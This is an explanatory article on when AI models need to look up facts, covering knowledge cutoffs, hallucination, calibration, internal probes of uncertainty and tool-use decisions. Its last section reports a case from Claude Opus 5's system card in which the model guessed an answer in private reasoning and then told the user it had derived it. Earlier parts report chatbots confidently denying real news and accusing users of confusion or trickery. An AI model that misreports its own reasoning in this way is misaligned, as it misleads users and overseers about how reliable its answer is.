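# When an AI model should look for facts before it answers

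## What is the difference between a confident answer and a grounded one?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Training on an enormous amount of writing adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until its predictions are good. Those numbers end up storing much of what the writing contained, so the model can answer many questions without looking anything up. Researchers call what it can recall this way its parametric knowledge.

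Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can also search the web, read a file, run a calculator or ask the person for a detail before they reply. An answer is grounded when material the model has examined supports its factual claims. Confidence is a matter of wording, and a model can word an answer firmly whether or not it has checked anything.

### The morning of 3 January 2026

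On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, when the news was already out, Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had done it. It also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results from Wired's report. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity's reply rejected the premise of the question and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

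CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, attributes ChatGPT's wrong answer to "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools". Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used it was September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on Monday, 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model over a weekend, so the weights presumably held no more about the raid than they had on Saturday.

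The search tool was certainly available. *Introducing ChatGPT search* (OpenAI, 2024) says that ChatGPT "will choose to search the web based on what you ask", and a later note adds that search was open to everyone from February 2025, with no sign-up. Perplexity also had search, but its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on the reply.

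A single repeat test two days later is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after Wired, found the problem gone and suspected a patch. But a patch made within hours could hardly have involved retraining the model either; it would have had to change what the system looks up or the text it is given. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) offers stronger evidence. When its reporter asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT drew on news articles. When asked whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president. Republic World gives August 2025 as the cutoff of the model behind ChatGPT. If that is right, Trump had already been back in office for seven months when the training data ended, so the cutoff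 cannot explain why ChatGPT said he was not president.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for tools with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center replied that it is "a product defect" when a company advertises live search and the product does not use it on a plain current-events question. Marcus blames language models themselves, which he describes as stuck at the time of their training. That is fair for a model on its own, but it explains less about the products, since Claude and Gemini are also built on language models and did not make the error that same morning.

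In 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then corrected itself once it had live information. It could not have searched before giving its first answers, but it could have avoided the error by saying that its data stopped in 2024 and that it could not tell the date.

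### What a model has to work with

Cutoffs are later now, but a gap remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026, so that model's knowledge was already at least two months old when it came out on 1 September.

A model's knowledge can also become patchy well before its declared cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for the dates at which the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic declared a cutoff of January 2025, had patchy knowledge of the news from nearly two years before that date. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events.

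A model's context can supply facts that its weights lack. The context is the text the model can read when it answers, including the conversation, any files, search results, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app, for a model with a cutoff of November 2024, included a line that named Donald Trump as president and gave the date of his inauguration. A similar line would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake about who held the office. A model has a knowledge gap when the answer depends on a fact that it doesn't reliably remember and that isn't in its context.

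Search adds text to the model's context through a tool call, a request that the model writes for another program to carry out. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, gives a complete example. Claude says it will look up the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then writes a structured request that names the search tool and contains the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and add the results to the context, each with a title, a web address and the date the page was last updated. The model then answers that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan, with a link to Wikipedia and a short quotation from the page. The quotation includes the date but ends before any mention of a town. A reader who checks only the quotation can confirm the date but not the birthplace, which is a reason to judge grounding for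 each claim rather than for the whole answer.

A decisive claim is a factual claim whose falsity would change the answer. In ChatGPT's reply to Wired, the decisive claim was that no capture had taken place. The reply also described recent tensions between the two countries, and that description may have been entirely accurate.

That claim was a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model that cannot fill the gap can instead decline to give a definite answer, which is called abstention. Anthropic (2026) measures both with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or documents. Testers ask about 41 subjects and mark each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. Since the three shares add up to 100%, it must have declined less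 often.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they don't know. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know and not to speculate. On questions about events after the last drop in its accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined or evaded 95.1% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did so only 32.2% of the time, although its average score on those events was 0.19 out of 2.

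Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Measuring calibration takes many answers, because any single claim made with 80% confidence could be true or false. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) makes a coarse measurement using 2,226 facts. It compares the share a model claims to know with the share it gets right in a separate test. The model over-claims if the first share is larger and under-reports if it is smaller. The two shares could still match if a model claimed to know one half of the facts and got only the other half right, so the study also computes accuracy separately for the facts each model claims to know and those it claims not to know.

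### Confident, correct and grounded

An answer can be confident, correct and grounded in any combination. People therefore can't safely take a firm tone as a sign of knowledge or a link as a sign of truth, though they tend to do both.

A lucky guess can be right without being grounded. On 5 January, a model with no access to news could have answered "yes" when asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, and it would have been right. The same answer on 2 January, also given without evidence, would have been wrong. Because of such lucky guesses, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) left yes/no questions out of the memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factual tests from Google. Other formats do not remove luck entirely. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, chance alone would get about 27% of the facts right.

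When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" without looking anything up. The answer is confident, correct and ungrounded, but unlike a lucky guess, it would be right again if the user reworded the question or asked on another day, so no web search is needed. Memory is less reliable on obscure facts, and the model's tone gives little sign of this. Cheng and colleagues' memory test includes questions such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, declined to answer only 1.4% of the questions, and 22.4% of the answers it gave were wrong. The team kept only questions that five other models had all failed, so the error rate on everyday questions should be lower.

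A grounded answer can still be wrong if the source the model examined is wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking, as he tells it in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI answer still ranked Germain first. He thinks his own BBC article helped, since it repeated the invented result even while calling it untrue. By the definition above, those answers were grounded because they were tied to a source that somebody could inspect, even though the source was false.

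A model can also be less confident than its sources justify. In the Republic World test, ChatGPT's first answer drew on the right material, news articles about the capture, but treated the reports as speculation.

A model can also be better than another at recalling facts but worse at keeping to a source. Alongside the memory test, Cheng and colleagues ran one in which a model must write a long answer that stays within a document it has been given. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the memory test and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6%, but on the document test o3 scored 36.2% and Claude 62.1%. A high recall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep to the evidence it is given.

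### Three places where a missing fact may be

A model has to fill a knowledge gap with facts from the outside world, from material it already has, or from the person asking.

The capture of Maduro was a fact about the outside world, as are prices, scores and laws. With such facts, the risk is under-searching, which means answering without a search that was needed. The need is not always as obvious as it was that morning, because a question may give no sign that its answer can change over time. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The model relied on outdated US standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's training data probably ended.

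For other questions, the fact is already in the conversation. One prompt in Cheng and colleagues' document test contains a text on how US federal courts have read a spending rule about medical marijuana, followed by the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" The model has to read the text to find the answer. A web search would probably be over-searching, which means searching when it cannot improve the answer, and it might bring in a different ruling by the same court.

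Some facts have to come from the user. A web search won't show how many people a restaurant table is for or what they can eat. Software can sometimes fill in such facts without asking. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may estimate a user's city from their device's network address, and it may include in the search a stored note that the user has mentioned being vegan. The location estimate can be wrong, for instance when a VPN makes the user appear to be somewhere else, in which case OpenAI advises putting the city in the question.

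## Which questions depend on facts the model may not have?

A question that sounds like a request for an opinion can depend on facts the model may not have. Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should I exercise my stock options before I leave next month?" Exercising the options means using an employee's right to buy shares in the company at a fixed price. A sound answer depends on what the option agreement allows after the employee leaves, current tax rules, what the company is worth now, and how much money the person can spare. A model can recall a lot about stock options in general, but of those four things it may remember only the tax rules, and perhaps an old version of them.

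A model has five main kinds of knowledge gaps: events after its training cutoff, facts that change, obscure facts, private or local facts, and facts that nobody has. These kinds overlap; the value of a small private company, for instance, is obscure, private and changing.

### Events after the cutoff and facts that change

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff are the clearest case. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models on news events without giving them any documents. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions (78%) about events from January 2020 to April 2024. The six models tested correctly answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after all of their cutoffs. The two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Some of the correct answers may not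 reflect knowledge of new events, because a question about a 2025 event can depend on an older fact.

Other facts were true during training but have changed since. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a test that sorts questions by how fast their answers change. The breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping never changes. The number of vehicle models Tesla offers changes over several years, and Brad Pitt's most recent film changes within a year or so. In April 2023, GPT-4 without search gave the right main answer to 69.0% of the never-changing questions, 35.2% of the slow-changing ones and 14.4% of the fast-changing ones. It refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, which explains much of its low score on them.

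FreshQA's "never-changing" label means only that an answer won't change in the future, so a model can still be out of date on it. One question in that group asks whether the US copyright on Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has expired. The answer will always be yes now, but the copyright expired only in 2023, and GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

A model may also give outdated answers about things that changed before its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from medical guidelines that the issuing body had later revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one about 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the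 current guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The team suggests that training data mentions new guidelines less often than established ones. If so, a model may keep giving the old advice even after training on the new guideline.

Anthropic distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff" in its documentation, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations.

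### Obscure facts

A model's memory also fails on old, stable facts that few people write about. The classic test is PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about things like who directed a film or what someone's occupation was. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built it from an online database for *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page's monthly views. Models generally did better on popular subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 35% right overall but only 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions, where GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model, got 16%. The team concluded that larger models would mostly improve on popular facts and would improve little on obscure ones.

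Models have improved since then. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. The easiest levels no longer challenge the leading models, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the second-hardest. The hardest level includes questions about the research fields of computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. The leading models score only about 22–28% on that level, partly through lucky guesses.

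Larger models recalled far more facts in Li's results. Among models with a known number of parameters, each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not recall detectably more than older ones of the same size. A small model released this year therefore probably lacks about as many facts as one of the same size from 2023, even if it reasons much better.

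The best models have improved fast on expert questions too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The highest score was 39%. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out questions that had become too easy. The model still didn't give a fully correct answer to about a fifth of the questions.

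A model that fails to answer a question may still have the fact in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model usually succeeded, they counted the fact as stored. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts.

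The team then asked about each fact without the surrounding text, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and another which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it passed all four questions. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages, but for only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it could write out its reasoning before answering, the first figure rose by 11.3 points and the second by 20.1. So a model can fail to recall a fact that it would recall if asked another way, and sometimes more thinking lets it recall the fact without a search. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers tend to give it priority in training data.

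A model's recall can be more accurate for some facts about a subject than for others. *LABEL* (2026) tested small open models on medicines. Qwen2.5-7B got 56.0% right on what a drug treats but only 25.1% on when a patient must not take it. The gap may be smaller in larger models. Still, a fluent account of a drug's uses is poor evidence that the model can also recall the drug's dangers.

### Private facts and facts nobody has

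A model's training data almost certainly never included a particular employee's option agreement, a company's unpublished code or a patient's medical history, so better recall won't help with questions about them. The model has learned only the typical case. For example, many US companies give departing employees 90 days to exercise their options. A model that assumes 90 days will be right for many people but badly wrong for someone whose agreement allows 30, and both would get the same answer. Similarly, when a programmer asks why a function returns an empty list, a model that hasn't opened the file can only explain why such functions usually do that.

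Nobody knows what the company's shares will sell for in three years, or whether a larger firm will buy the company first. A search can find forecasts and the record of similar companies, which may be useful, but not the answer. Facts that nobody knows yet are easy to confuse with facts that only insiders know, such as what a private company is worth today. US companies that grant options usually commission a valuation of their shares about once a year, and the employee can ask for the latest figure.

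### Advice, policy and ethics

Questions about what people should do, or whether something is wrong, can depend on facts too, though this is often less obvious than with a question about yesterday's match or the latest iPhone. Whether a town should lower its speed limit to 30 km/h depends partly on how much drivers would slow down and how many injuries this would prevent. Most people's answer to whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive would depend on whether lobsters feel pain.

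A model can reason sensibly from a false claim, and its answer will still sound like good judgement. In Guan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 chose outdated recommendations that had once been official advice, so a patient would have had little reason to doubt them. Asking the model to think harder about the patient's interests would not have helped much, because it was wrong about what the current guideline was.

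The remedy is to find the decisive claims before giving the answer. One procedure has five steps:

1. State a provisional answer.
2. List the factual claims it needs.
3. Mark each claim as known, doubtful or unknown.
4. Ask whether the answer would change if the claim were false.
5. Check the claims that are doubtful or unknown and would change the answer.

Suppose the person asking about stock options works in the United States and can buy 10,000 shares at $2 each. The model's provisional answer is "Yes, exercise them before you leave, or you will lose them." Its list might look like this:

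| Claim | Status | If the claim is false | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options expire on the day the employee leaves | Unknown | The employee can decide later | Option agreement |
| The shares are worth more than $2 each | Unknown | Don't buy | Company's latest valuation |
| The employee can afford the tax | Doubtful | Buy fewer shares, or none | Current tax rules and the employee's income |
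| The employee can spare $20,000 | Unknown | Buy fewer shares, or none | The employee |
| The employee may choose not to buy | Known | The advice would be pointless | No check needed |
| The company handles purchases online | Doubtful | Same answer, more paperwork | No check needed |

Four of the six claims need checking. If the agreement gives the employee 90 days after leaving, the provisional answer was wrong about the deadline. The employee could leave first, wait to see whether a new valuation comes out, and then decide.

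The order of the checks also matters, because one phone call about the valuation might make the other checks unnecessary. If the latest valuation is $7 a share, the employee would have a paper gain of $50,000. Under US rules, that gain can count as income for the alternative minimum tax, a parallel tax calculation, even though the employee has sold nothing. The exempt amount changes every year, so the model should then look up the current rules. At $2.05 a share, the gain would be only $500 and the tax would hardly matter. At $1.50, there would be little reason to pay $2, so the model could skip the questions about tax and savings. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on what is at stake.

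### Where the procedure fails

A model can't check a premise that it hasn't noticed. The planned leaving date is a premise of the stock-option question and of every line of the table. But employees usually earn the right to exercise their options in stages, so if a large batch becomes available a week after that date, staying one more week could be worth more than anything else on the list.

Some false premises appear in the question's wording. FreshQA includes the question "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" He did not play in the tournament, because of his vaccination status. Vu and colleagues found that several models could reject such questions when the prompt told them to check the premise first. It therefore makes sense to list the question's assumptions along with the claims behind the answer. This is less likely to help with the leaving date, which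 the question mentions only in passing and which accurately describes the employee's plan.

A model may also mark a claim as known because it recalls only one side of a disagreement. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. A model that remembers only one of these dates has no obvious reason to mark it as doubtful. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which published sources conflict. The best of the 32 models tested, Kimi K3, gave every documented answer on 52.4% of the questions and only some of them on another 45.3%. The team looked for these conflicts in web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard, so the conflicts are probably more obscure than most disputes.

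Considering the claims one at a time can also hide a problem. Suppose the employee can spend at most $30,000, the shares cost $20,000, and the model estimates the tax at $5,000. If the tax is really $9,000, or if the estimate is right but moving house will cost $4,000, the total is $29,000, which the employee can still afford. If both are true, the total is $33,000, which is over the limit. Neither claim is decisive alone, so a model following step 4 would skip both.

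Finally, people can agree on every fact and still disagree. Suppose the employee has 90 days to decide, the shares are valued at $7, the tax is affordable, and the purchase would take half of the employee's savings. One adviser recommends buying because the likely gain is large. Another recommends against it because the company could fail and the employee would lose the money. Even if they agree on the odds of failure, they disagree about how much of a person's savings it is reasonable to risk for a large gain, and no search will settle that for the employee. Similarly, two people who agree that the lobster feels pain may still disagree about whether a cook has to care.

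## Can a model tell that it does not know something?

In step 3 of the procedure for finding decisive claims, the model marks each claim as known, doubtful or unknown. This step is a weak point because the marks are useful only if they match what the model can recall. Models are fairly good at recognizing that a name is unfamiliar, but much worse at noticing that they don't know a particular fact about a familiar subject. Researchers can also find signs of doubt in a model's internal activity when its answer shows none.

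### Four ways to measure doubt

Suppose someone asks a model what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The simplest measure of doubt is the probability the model gives its own answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it might give "1494" 95% or only 30%. Reading this number takes almost no computation, but a low one can also mean that the probability was split between two wordings of the same answer.

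Another approach is to ask the model the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. If the question asks for a year and the model answers 1494 every time, it probably has a stable memory of the date. If it gives six different years, it is guessing. But ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it ten times.

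You can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the rating is just more generated text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which such ratings often failed to match the model's accuracy.

The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers give the model many questions, record which ones it gets right, and train the probe to predict this from the activations. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly probe open models.

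Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability, called P(True), that it was correct. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions if the questions were in the right format. On open-ended questions, the estimates improved when a model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them.

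The team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without looking at any proposed answer. P(IK) is more useful for deciding whether to search because it is available before the model writes anything. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there. P(IK) also rose when the context contained relevant source material, as it should, since a model given the right document no longer lacks the information it needs.

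Many later studies report a score called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a measure of doubt gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than to a randomly chosen question it gets right. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. For example, a probe might give doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two right ones. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

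AUROC reflects only how a measure ranks questions, so a measure can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. The score also depends on the choice of questions. It is easier to separate a question about the capital of France from one about a treaty that never existed than to separate questions about two real but obscure treaties.

### How a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. They asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. One feature was active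 almost only on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active almost only on unknown ones, such as "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men".

Boosting the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 decline almost all of a sample of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Boosting the "known" feature made the model decline slightly less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, it gave a date of birth, 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

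The team also found part of the mechanism. To answer a question about a film, later parts of the model have to draw on the film's name and extract the facts stored with it. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced the attention those parts gave to the name. The features came from the base version of Gemma, before any chat training, so Google's chat training probably built on a distinction that already existed.

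Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In outline, it works like this:

1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates them further. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says that it can't find a record of him.
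3. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball".
4. Once the default is suppressed, the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce, whether or not it has the fact.

A model can answer wrongly when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known entity" features, and when the team suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

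Such a signal should help with new names. Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on the titles of 283 songs released after their training data ended, and the "unknown" feature was active more often on them. The signal should help much less with new facts about familiar names. ChatGPT surely knew Nicolás Maduro's name in January 2026, but it could not have inferred from the name that US forces had just captured him.

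These accounts are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and boosting the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer models may work differently.

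Recognising a name is also easier than predicting an error. Ferrando and colleagues searched a chat version of Gemma for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.73. When they asked Gemma 2 directly whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it favoured "yes" even for the unknown ones.

Cheang and colleagues measured how much harder it is to detect errors about familiar subjects. They put 12,293 factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the connection through which the subject's name influences the prediction, and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change meant that the error came from something the model associated with the subject. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, was born in Chicago,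 a city that often appears alongside his name in training data. A small change meant that the error had little to do with the subject, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about.

For Llama 3, measures based on internal signals detected the unconnected errors well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. On the errors built on an association, they scored between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this gap comes from how the team sorted the errors, since it put the ones that most resemble correct recall in the second group. Still, errors in that group made up 16% of Llama 3's wrong answers, and they were concentrated on popular subjects, where a user is least likely to expect an error. Some of small models' errors about who must not take a medicine may be of this kind, since the medicine's name can be very familiar.

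### Testing whether models can tell when they need a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied the decision that matters in practice, whether to answer directly or get help. Their test, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools, and covers three kinds of need:

- **Calculation.** No model needs a calculator for 20 + 20, but multiplying an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one is another matter.
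- **Knowledge.** The questions range from the capital of France to the year of the "Accord of Velmorath", a treaty that the team made up.
- **Reliable execution.** The model has to follow a procedure without a slip, such as working out what a one-line program prints, or how many times a loop runs when the answer is 111.

Three of the environments use chains of three steps, where each step depends on the one before. The team tested six open models, four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two of Meta's Llama 3. Without tools, the models solved on average 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. A model with good judgement would therefore answer most of the easy tasks directly and use a tool for most of the hard ones.

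The models over-used tools when they had no special instructions. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The team first tried to fix this by changing the prompt, then by having the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The table shows the average effects of these two approaches and the team's own method on the 2,250 test tasks without chains.

| Method | Change in tool calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
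|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| The "expensive" prompt, with reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 |
| Probe&Prefill (the team's method) | −0.48 | −1.7 |

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. When told that tools were expensive, the models made nearly half a call fewer per task, but they also made fewer calls on the hard tasks, where their accuracy fell by 11.1 points.

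The average misleadingly makes reasoning first look like the worst option, because the two Llama models would write that they were going to call a tool and then fail to produce a valid request. Even with no instruction to save calls, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. This formatting failure is little evidence about the model's judgement. For Qwen3-14B, reasoning under the ordinary prompt reduced tool calls by 28% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

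The team then looked for a better signal inside the models. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. For each model, they trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. On the 2,250 test tasks, the six probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96, but still misclassified 11% to 15% of the tasks.

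Probe&Prefill uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's score is below a chosen threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. On average, this method cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The "expensive" prompt cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by five times as much.

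The results also varied widely between models. The four Qwen models lost about 1.5 points on average, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2 points, but the probe probably contributed little to that gain, because the model largely ignored the opening sentence and its accuracy stayed at 88% to 89% at every threshold tested.

### Do models "already know"?

The paper's title claims that models already know when to call tools. However, a probe could get a high AUROC on When2Tool without being able to tell whether a model lacks a fact about something real. The hard knowledge tasks are all about invented things, such as fictional treaties, made-up card games and custom ciphers, so a probe could do well on them by detecting strange names, as Gemma's "unknown" feature does. Very long numbers are also easy to detect.

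Sun and colleagues partly tested this. They trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and used it to steer Qwen3-4B in the same way. At about the same number of tool calls, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with this probe and 84.8% with the original. The original probe apparently picked up a little more than difficulty, though part of the gap may come from its larger training set. The team acknowledges that the original probe may still depend on surface cues.

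Questions about real things are a better test. On six standard sets of such questions, probes trained on Qwen3-4B had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84, well below the 0.95 for the same model on When2Tool. The effect of steering also varied. On HotpotQA, where a question combines two facts, the model made half as many searches and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, which mostly needs one fact, it made 6% fewer searches and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. Each test had 250 questions, so each change in accuracy is a difference of seven questions and could be chance.

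Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Similarly, a blood test can reveal diabetes in someone who doesn't know they have it, but only because the laboratory has learned from other patients what to look for. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the model behaves differently. Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. both did this with the signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so there is good evidence that models use it. Probe&Prefill instead leaves the model's internal signal unchanged and adds a sentence from outside.

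However, models can put more of this information into words than the paper's argument implies. The team also asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of the answer "No" in place of the probe's score. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% with the probe. Asking for a confidence score out of 100 was cruder, because the model gave so many tasks the same score that three of the five cutoffs the team tried produced identical results.

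For a developer, it may be enough that the software around the model can use the signal, even if the model itself cannot. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's uncertainty from its internal states and retrieves documents when the uncertainty is high. It outperformed earlier methods of deciding when to retrieve, on both simple and complex questions.

### Overconfidence in Claude Opus 5

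The studies so far used small or older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has evidence on a much stronger model, and two of its findings seem at first to conflict.

In one test of overconfidence, a teammate shows Claude a command for a program that the model has not seen in training, then asks it to do something similar. The teammate's command would not have worked. Claude should read the program's documentation before running anything, because a wrong guess could change something on the system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a scale from 1 to 5, higher than every earlier Claude model.

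Yet the summary of the same document reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The finding comes from an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. In one episode, the model faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it chose B because that was the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked this out. Most of the cases involved mathematics. Anthropic gives no rate, so it is unclear how common such cases were.

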